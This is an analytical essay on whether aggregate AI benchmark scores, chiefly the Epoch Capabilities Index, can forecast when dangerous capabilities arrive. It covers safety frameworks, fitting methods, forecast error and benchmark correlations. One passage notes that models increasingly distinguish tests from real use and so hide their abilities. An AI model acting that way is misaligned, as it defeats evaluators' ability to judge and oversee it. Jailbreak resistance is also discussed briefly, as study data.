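# Whether aggregate AI benchmark scores can forecast the onset of dangerous capabilities

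## What is being forecast, and from what

Developers and governments want to know in advance when AI models will be able to help someone carry out a major cyber attack or build a biological weapon, or to speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee. The onset of such a dangerous capability is when a model first has it at a stated level of reliability. One way to forecast onset is to start from an aggregate score, a single number that summarizes a model's results on many tests. Aggregate scores have risen fairly steadily for years. The alternative is to track tests of the specific abilities each kind of harm requires.

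### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like the written part of a driving test. People use benchmarks to compare AI models.

An aggregate score combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, so two models with the same score may perform very differently on a particular benchmark. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks using a formula that the next section explains. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other measures need not rise at a constant rate as the score does. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length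 of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

A specific marker is a test of one ability that a particular harm depends on, such as completing a simulated network attack. A capability profile is a set of scores for different abilities, kept separate rather than merged into one number. Some measures fall between these and a broad aggregate. For example, Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, each of them an average over a narrower field.

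A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, much as a town has to close its flood gates when the river reaches a set mark.

### Why a warning is worth having

Safeguards have to be in place before a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires them before release for a model that crosses a "High" threshold, and during development for one that crosses a "Critical" threshold. In the Critical case, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The safeguards include measures against misuse and security controls that stop outsiders from stealing the model. OpenAI acknowledged that building them would take much more planning and coordination across the company than measuring capabilities does. That work takes months, so a forecast is useful to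 the extent that it comes months before the capability.

Google DeepMind's original plan (2024) addressed the same concern by promising "early warning evaluations", tests run often enough to give the company notice before a model reached a threshold. If a model reached one before the protections were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols such as more precise warning tests. An unforeseen onset can therefore force the developer to pause, or expose everyone else to the danger if the developer doesn't follow its rules. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains in a note of April 2026 that the company now also tracks lower capability levels in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner.

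Some of these rules attach consequences to the forecast itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that a model "forecasted to reach" Critical capability needs additional safeguards during development, just like a model that has already reached it. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for companies that follow the European Union's code of practice, with a section for estimating the date, or range of dates, when their models will reach higher risk tiers.

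Governments need lead time as well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A trustworthy forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive would ease the dilemma, but past forecasts give some reason for caution. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release, although the mathematicians who described the problems had expected them to stump AI.

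Thresholds remove only part of the need to forecast dates. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts "predict-then-act" planning with "monitor-and-adapt" planning, which Dutch flood planners and the US military use. Thresholds suit the second style because they specify who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when. This makes them useful whatever one thinks of forecasts. But a developer with an if-then rule for what to do when a test comes back positive still has to decide how much to spend beforehand on safeguards that it may not need for another two years.

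### The four links

A forecast that begins with an aggregate score and ends with a date for real danger has to get four things right:

1. the aggregate score that models will have at a later date;
2. the score in one domain, such as cyber attack, that goes with that aggregate score;
3. the domain score at which a model meets the capability threshold;
4. the relation between meeting the threshold and a real ability to cause harm.

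A small calculation shows how an error in any of them moves the date. Let S be today's aggregate score and g the number of points it gains per month. Let T be the aggregate score at which a typical model would meet the threshold, and r the number of points by which a given model runs ahead of its aggregate score in the domain. Let L be the lag in months between meeting the threshold and being able to do real harm, which can be negative if a weaker model is already enough for some attackers. The wait in months is then

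(T − r − S) / g + L.

In a hypothetical case, the score is 150 today and rises one point a month, and the threshold is 162. The forecast is twelve months if the model has no head start in the domain and there is no lag between passing the test and posing a danger. If the score rises only three quarters of a point a month, the wait is sixteen months. If the model is five points ahead in the domain, the wait is seven months. Epoch uses a five-point gap to explain its domain indices, with an example model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. If the forecaster misjudged the threshold and it is actually 168, the wait is eighteen months. A six-month lag would also make the wait eighteen months.

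If the four errors are independent and each is typically three months, the forecast is typically off by six months (the square root of four times three squared). If they all push the date in the same direction, it is off by twelve. A smooth curve for the aggregate score is therefore weak evidence that the final date is precise, because the curve covers only the quantity S and its growth.

Even when no trend is being extrapolated, a domain score is only weakly linked to a threshold, because thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, while tests score what it does in an exercise. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses the word "validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. It says good standard tests are hard to build because research benchmarks fail to capture the complexities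 of the real world. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's routine tests as proxies: a low result can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a pass does not establish that it has.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) links thresholds to harm by calculating the expected harm from one type of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. AI can raise any of the three factors. The paper then scales the total down for a model that only vetted customers can reach, and up for one that anybody can download, copy and strip of its protections. So two developers with equally able models can create quite different amounts of danger, depending on how they release them. The paper presents its numerical inputs as illustrative guesses, and there is least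 evidence for the effect of release conditions.

The onset of a dangerous capability depends as much on the user as on the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height and an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has hardly any. AI adds some rungs, such as code, plans and troubleshooting, but it can't supply pathogen samples or centrifuges. The same rise in a score may be enough for the laboratory to reach the gate but leave the novice far below it, so a single threshold can have several onsets, one for each kind of user.

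### Why onset is hard to date even afterwards

Checking a forecast requires knowing when the event happened, and people often disagree about when a dangerous capability emerged, partly because developers word their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of three developers. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's level, in the September 2025 version of its framework, depends on results, and a model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version of its policy. The same model could therefore have an onset date under OpenAI's threshold but not yet under Google DeepMind's, and it could not have one under Anthropic's policy.

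Even a single company can use different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses.

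Developers sometimes declare a threshold crossed as a precaution, which is sensible safety policy but makes the declarations poor data on when a capability arrived. OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, as it did in August 2026 for the cyber capabilities of a model called Astra. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The date of such a declaration is when evaluators could no longer rule the capability out, and the capability itself may have arrived months later. Developers can also fail to declare a threshold that has been crossed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in November 2026, that Anthropic had made this mistake with its threshold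 for automated AI research.

The remaining difficulty is elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. More effort generally finds more ability, so OpenAI treats a one-off result as a lower bound. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, what software others may build a model into and how much computing power will be available when it runs. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide abilities altogether. Even a convincing demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date for onset, since the model may have had the ability from its release, before anyone tested it with good enough tools. A forecast that misses the recorded date by three months may still have been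 right, because forecasts can't be graded more precisely than the events can be dated.

### One number or many

People who favour a single number start from the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch points out that some of this agreement arises because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. There is also a strong practical argument for an aggregate score. A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score close to 0%, and a marker for an ability that no model yet has will stay near zero until shortly before onset. It therefore provides no trend to extend when a warning would be most valuable. An aggregate score has a trend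 based on years of data, and that trend continues after individual benchmarks reach saturation, when the best models all score too high to separate.

The opposing view is that an aggregate score can miss the specific capabilities that cause harm. CSIS concludes that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent, and cyber attack capabilities have advanced faster than biological ones partly because a cyber attack takes place entirely online. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged", since leading systems fail at some tasks that look easier than ones they master. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) holds that dangerous capabilities may precede artificial general intelligence under any definition of it, and notes that the leading developers tie their safety measures to specific capabilities for this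 reason. According to Epoch, a specialised model may score low on Epoch's index while being very capable in its own field. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the distances between points on the index follow from modelling assumptions, so a steady rise in score need not mean a steady rise in what models can do.

Much of the disagreement is about why abilities have risen together so far. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take their own work, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark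 scores look roughly the same in both worlds, so the correlations can't show which explanation is right. But the two worlds lead to different forecasts if developers shift their effort. In the contingent world, a developer that put most of its new training work into hacking could reach the cyber threshold many months earlier while its aggregate score barely moved.

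## How an aggregate score is calculated and extrapolated

The ECI starts from a table of test results in which most cells are empty, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a way to calculate a single score for each model from such a table. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of the company's safety researchers co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

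### The formula

Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope. The formula predicts the model's score on the benchmark from these three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(slope_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model should score close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

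On the paper's scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has 1.77. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 2.5 and slope 4. For GPT-5, the term in brackets is 0.15, four times that is 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 65%. For GPT-4o, the term is −0.73, which gives −2.92 and a score of about 5%. The older GPT-4, at 1.60, should get about 3%. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o therefore raises the score by only about two percentage points. The step from o3 (2.51) to GPT-5 is slightly smaller in capability but raises the score by about fourteen points. A benchmark separates models well only when they are close to its difficulty, so a long time series needs many overlapping benchmarks.

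Epoch AI's published results for three mathematics benchmarks illustrate the overlap. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. GPT-5 solved 87% of OTIS Mock AIME and 25% of the research-level FrontierMath. None of these tests alone gives a useful comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5. But several models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and others have scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. These paired scores show how much harder each test is than the one before, which allows an indirect comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.

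### Fitting the numbers

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch had run a few of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup. The other results came from outside sources, which often test different models in different ways.

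The unknowns are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, which a computer can estimate in a few seconds. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where data are thin.

This procedure does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, since only the differences matter, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index instead sets its scale with two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84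 units apart in the paper. One unit in the paper therefore equals about 24 ECI points.

The S-curve also determines what counts as an equal step in capability. Going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which counts equal percentage-point gains equally between those limits. It predicted scores left out of the fit about as well as the S-curve did. The choice of curve is therefore partly a convention, which is the basis for the objection that distances on the index follow from modelling assumptions. However, the fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, so the method does not build in the steady rise over time.

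### What Epoch has changed since the paper

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that replaced least squares. It gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. Epoch publishes the mean capability estimate for each model with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability if the fit's assumptions hold. The two anchor models have no interval because they define the scale, and the other models' intervals describe positions relative to them.

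The newer version also models noise more realistically. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the expected scatter shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of ten percentage points around an expected 50%, the standard deviation is six points around 90% and two around 1% or 99%. A model that scores 5% where the formula predicts 1% is then two standard deviations off, whereas least squares treated that gap as a small error.

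Epoch still requires at least four benchmarks per model, but at least four of the model's scores must now fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. If a model qualifies, Epoch keeps its other scores too. Under the paper's rule, a model with four scores of 99% would have qualified, even though it is hard to tell from such scores how good the model is.

In an example from the documentation, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of progress, the best models make that gain in two and a half years on WeirdML and in less than one year on ARC-AGI.

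### The record scores and their yearly rate

The table lists some of the models that set a new record on the index. GPT-4's score comes from an early edition of the index. The scores for o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 come from Epoch AI's data on the frontier, and Gemini 3 Pro's comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The news site ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5's score, and the last score in the table comes from Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

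| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
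| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to do this have gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before then and about 15 after, and advises caution about any estimate from before 2023. In the table, the 30-point rise from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra took just under two years, or about 15 points a year, which is consistent with both recent estimates.

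The pace is much less regular over shorter periods. The frontier gained 7 points in the seven months between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5, then 6 in the three months to GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who used only the last two records would get a rate of about 25 points a year. Small differences between rivals are even less informative. Claude Fable 5, for example, beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by one point. Extrapolating the longer trend gives a score of about 170 for a model that set a new record in mid-November 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported.

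### Extending the line

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 of their units a year, which is about 13 ECI points. They extended this trend by three years, which gives a gain of 1.65 units by October 2028, or three more jumps like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It also gives a final score of about 4.4, although adding 1.65 to GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 4.3, and a caption puts the gain at 1.8. With any of these figures, the result is around 190 on the ECI scale.

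The uncertainty in the slope matters more for dates. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Models would gain the 1.65 units in about two and a half years at the faster rate and about three years and eight months at the slower rate. So a forecast of three years could be about six months too long or eight months too short, even if progress stays linear.

Progress may not stay linear. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Computing power for training might grow more slowly, or AI systems might speed up AI research.

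Their backtest included such a change. It compared what the same method would have predicted at the start of September 2024 with the models of the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, so the forecast missed a change in how developers train models, which could not have been predicted from the earlier scores. Ho and colleagues chose this cutoff as a hard case because it came right before reasoning models appeared. One cutoff and one year of results are too little to estimate the size of a typical error.

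A modest error in the score can also mean a large error in the date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130. A forecast that added 8 points a year, Epoch's later estimate of the pace before the break, would have predicted a score of 150 at the end of 2026. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, sixteen months earlier. This forecast is cruder than the paper's, but a safety team that had planned around the 2026 date would have had no time left to prepare.

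The paper's forecast has done better so far. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, a gain of 13 points a year gives about 164 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. A score of 167 is near the top of the range implied by the paper's interval for the slope. The trend has therefore held up for the nine months after publication, although the models again scored somewhat above the central line.

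### What moves the score when the model stays the same

An ECI value depends on every other result in the table, so it can change after a model's release. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models with no new data. In an early edition with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, o3 scored about 144, and it now scores 147. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress. A score also depends on the model's settings. In the same early edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 in its ordinary mode and 142.5 when allowed to reason at length before each answer.

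To test whether the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the index a hundred times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But this test can't show how the trend would change if the collection included other kinds of benchmarks, and they acknowledge a likely bias towards mathematics and reasoning. This is a serious gap for dangerous capabilities. Only one benchmark on their list, Cybench, tests hacking, and Epoch had to add many others to build its separate cyber index.

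Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the fit, even though the models' answers are unchanged. For example, a model might perform like a typical 150 on three benchmarks and like a 158 on a fourth, which tests coding. With equal weights, its overall score is about 152. Splitting the coding benchmark in two raises the score to just over 153. Two coding benchmarks from different makers can have much the same effect if they test nearly the same skill. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions, as designers of school tests do, but for many benchmarks only an average score is published.

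Developers can choose which results to publish, and they can train models for the benchmarks that customers look at. Epoch AI counters the first problem by running tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones. It has less protection against the second. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train harder towards benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models.

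Ho and colleagues looked for both effects by comparing two groups of recent benchmarks. The first group had nine benchmarks for which a major developer had published a result at least once, and the second had ten for which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, so the difference isn't statistically significant. I would not read this as a clean bill of health, 

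because nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a modest effect, and a developer can train towards a benchmark without ever publishing a result on it.

There are too few hard benchmarks for the best models. When these models score close to 100% on most tests, tiny differences in score have a large effect on their estimated ECI. On ARC-AGI alone, which has a slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 ECI points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 3.3, or almost three months of progress. A few faulty questions can cause a difference that large. New, harder benchmarks help, but at first nearly every model scores close to zero on them, which Ho and colleagues think leads the fit to overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro's interval in the table is almost seven points wide, or half a year of progress, and extends further above the estimate than below it.

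More elaborate versions of the index can be even less stable. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside project, adds human test-takers to the scale, from the average person to committees of experts. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that placed the humans slightly differently, which moved the project's dates by a few months to years.

### Averages and head-to-head votes

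The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of benchmark results. It included ten benchmarks in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. An average is easy to understand, but it doesn't estimate how difficult each benchmark is, so if the company replaces an easy benchmark with a hard one, every model's score falls. In the ECI, the fit would give the new benchmark a high difficulty, and the models' scores would stay roughly the same.

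The company changed its index twice in one week in September 2026, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* recounts. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 on version 4.1.1. Version 4.2 dropped a saturated science test and added new ones, which cut the lead to two points, 57 to 55. Three days later, the models tied at 53 on version 4.3, though neither model had changed.

Comparisons over a longer period can be badly wrong for the same reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, but the same model scored 50 on version 4.3. In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anyone comparing the published figures for June and November would conclude that there had been no progress. To find a trend in this index, a forecaster has to use scores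 from a single version, and a version may last only days.

Other rankings use votes from people who compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. Each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which models. The mathematics resembles the ECI's, with an opposing model in place of the benchmark. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists ratings for web development of 1797 for Astra and 1762 for Fable 5.1. On the usual Elo scale, a 35-point lead means that Astra should win about 55% of their direct comparisons.

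Ratings based on votes between models' answers have no ceiling, so they don't saturate as benchmarks do. But they need a steady supply of votes, and Epoch excludes them from the ECI because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. A more basic weakness for forecasting danger is that a preference for one model's answers doesn't show that either model can complete a given task.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used all three kinds of score to study how outdated the models in academic papers are, with the ECI as the main measure and the other two as checks. Across 12,668 papers, the median paper tested models 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time, or about nine months of progress at the current rate. A forecaster who judges AI capabilities from published studies is therefore relying on results from models well behind the frontier.

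## How much of a model's performance one number captures

Forecasting the aggregate score helps predict when a danger will arise only if the ability behind that danger changes with the score. Statisticians call the difference between a model's actual result and the result its aggregate score predicts a residual. The smaller the residuals, the less a forecaster gains by tracking each ability separately.

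### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A coding result therefore predicts a model's rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics result does.

The study's summary gives the number of benchmarks as 17, but its description of the method gives 15, as does Epoch AI's newsletter. The description also gives 0.68 for pairs within a category and 0.79 for pairs across categories. These two figures are probably swapped, since the summary and the newsletter both have them the other way round.

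A pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time, so the medians are more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

The ECI correlates even more strongly with the benchmarks, with a median of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. The average of seven unrelated tests would still correlate at about 0.38 with each of them, and seven is about the number of scores a typical model had in Ho and colleagues' data. This overlap inflates the correlation of 0.90 but can't fully explain it. A benchmark that correlates at only 0.46 with an index it helped to determine must measure something the index mostly misses.

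### A general component and a smaller one

Principal component analysis treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for every benchmark. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A model's position along one of these directions, called components, is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. If all the scores rose together in fixed proportion, the points would lie on a line and the first component would account for all the variance.

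When Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the first component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Burnham calls this component general capability because a model that scores high on it does well on nearly all the benchmarks.

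The second component gave large positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work as an agent, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". He took it as slight evidence for the "contingent" world, in which developers have to develop each ability separately, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

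The Claudiness component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with the components of random data of the same shape, and all the smaller components were consistent with noise. However, his method probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are. Most models lack results on many benchmarks, and he filled each gap with an average from the five most similar cases. Averaging tends to hide the ways a model departs from the general pattern.

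Even a small second component could matter for dangerous capabilities. An automated cyber attack is a long task that an agent carries out on computers, so a model with a high Claudiness score might be better at it than we would expect from its ECI. This is a conjecture, because the benchmarks with large weights on the component don't test hacking.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), looked at dangerous knowledge directly. It examined whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety really measure general capability. The study tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics and common-sense questions. Each model's capability score was its position on the first principal component of the results, which accounted for 71% of the variance. The study then calculated the rank correlation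 between the capability score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

One of these benchmarks was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Its correlations with general capability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cyber security. The signs are negative because the study counts a correct answer as less safe. More capable models therefore had more hazardous knowledge, and ranking models by a general score also ranked them quite accurately by that knowledge. Training compute correlated with WMDP results about as strongly, at −0.911, −0.830 and −0.857.

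Knowledge is only one part of what a biological attack requires, and the models in the study varied widely in ability. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Llama 3 with 70 billion and the even stronger Mixtral 8x22B. Over such a range, the strong models beat the weak ones on almost any test, but a developer deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards is usually comparing it with models much closer in ability.

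General capability was a much poorer guide to a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals. Ren and colleagues found that this resistance had correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 with the capability score. The danger from a released model depends on its resistance as well as its knowledge, so two models with the same general score and the same knowledge of biology could still pose different risks.

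### The trend that all abilities share

A more basic problem with correlations like these is that newer models are better at most things, so any two abilities that improve over time will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports how closely models' scores follow their release dates, using a type of rank correlation that can be converted into the share of pairs in which the newer model did better. On hacking exercises the correlation was 0.944, so the newer model did better in roughly 97% of pairs. On FrontierMath it was 0.867, or about 93% of pairs. The models would therefore rank in nearly the same order on hacking and research mathematics even if the two drew on entirely separate skills. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the correlation was only 0.067, so the newer model did better in barely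 more than half of the pairs.

A made-up example makes the problem precise. Suppose that two abilities each rise by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the ECI, and share nothing except this trend. Individual models scatter around the trend in each ability with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the scatter in one ability is independent of the scatter in the other. If developers release models evenly over W years, the trend contributes a variance of (14W)²/12 to each ability and the scatter contributes 5², or 25. The correlation between the abilities is the trend's share of the total:

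correlation = ((14W)² / 12) / ((14W)² / 12 + 25)

| Period over which the models appeared | Variance from the trend | Variance from scatter | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 | 25 | 0.14 |
| 1 year | 16.3 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 2 years | 65.3 | 25 | 0.72 |
| 3 years | 147 | 25 | 0.85 |

The abilities would look closely linked to a researcher with three years of models and almost unrelated to one with six months of models, even though the scatter is the same in both cases. At 14 points a year, five points of scatter equal about four months of progress. That four-month figure is the one that matters for dating onset, because about a third of models would be more than four months ahead of or behind the trend, however high the correlation.

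In this example, a forecaster would predict the second ability more accurately from a model's release date than from its score on the first ability. Predictions from the release date are typically off by 5 points. Using the first ability and the best-fitting line through three years of models, the typical error rises to almost 7 points, or nearly six months of progress, because the first ability's own scatter adds to the error.

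Onset also depends on the first model to acquire an ability, which will seldom be a typical one. If five developers release models at the same time, each with the same 5-point scatter, the best of the five will on average be about 6 points above the trend. The ability would then arrive about five months earlier than forecast for a typical model.

The general rise in scores over time inflates some of Epoch AI's correlations more than others. Epoch's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so they have much more opportunity to correlate with other benchmarks that cover many years than Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories that covers only models released since December 2024. For the same reason, agreement between two aggregate scores is weak evidence. The capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) correlates at 0.93 with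 the ECI across 504 models, but also at 0.88 with release date across 757. *The Price of Intelligence* concedes that almost any competent measure would pass these checks, and it leaves open whether capability is one dimension or several.

### What remains after removing date or size

Researchers can test for the problem by fitting a line or curve that predicts each benchmark score from the release date, subtracting the prediction, and checking whether the remainders still correlate across benchmarks. In the made-up example, the remainders would have a correlation of zero.

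Scores on real benchmarks are strongly correlated, even after accounting for release date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. After Krakauer removed its effect, the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance, compared with 90% before. The adjusted scores had an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, so a model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date was usually good at science for its date too.

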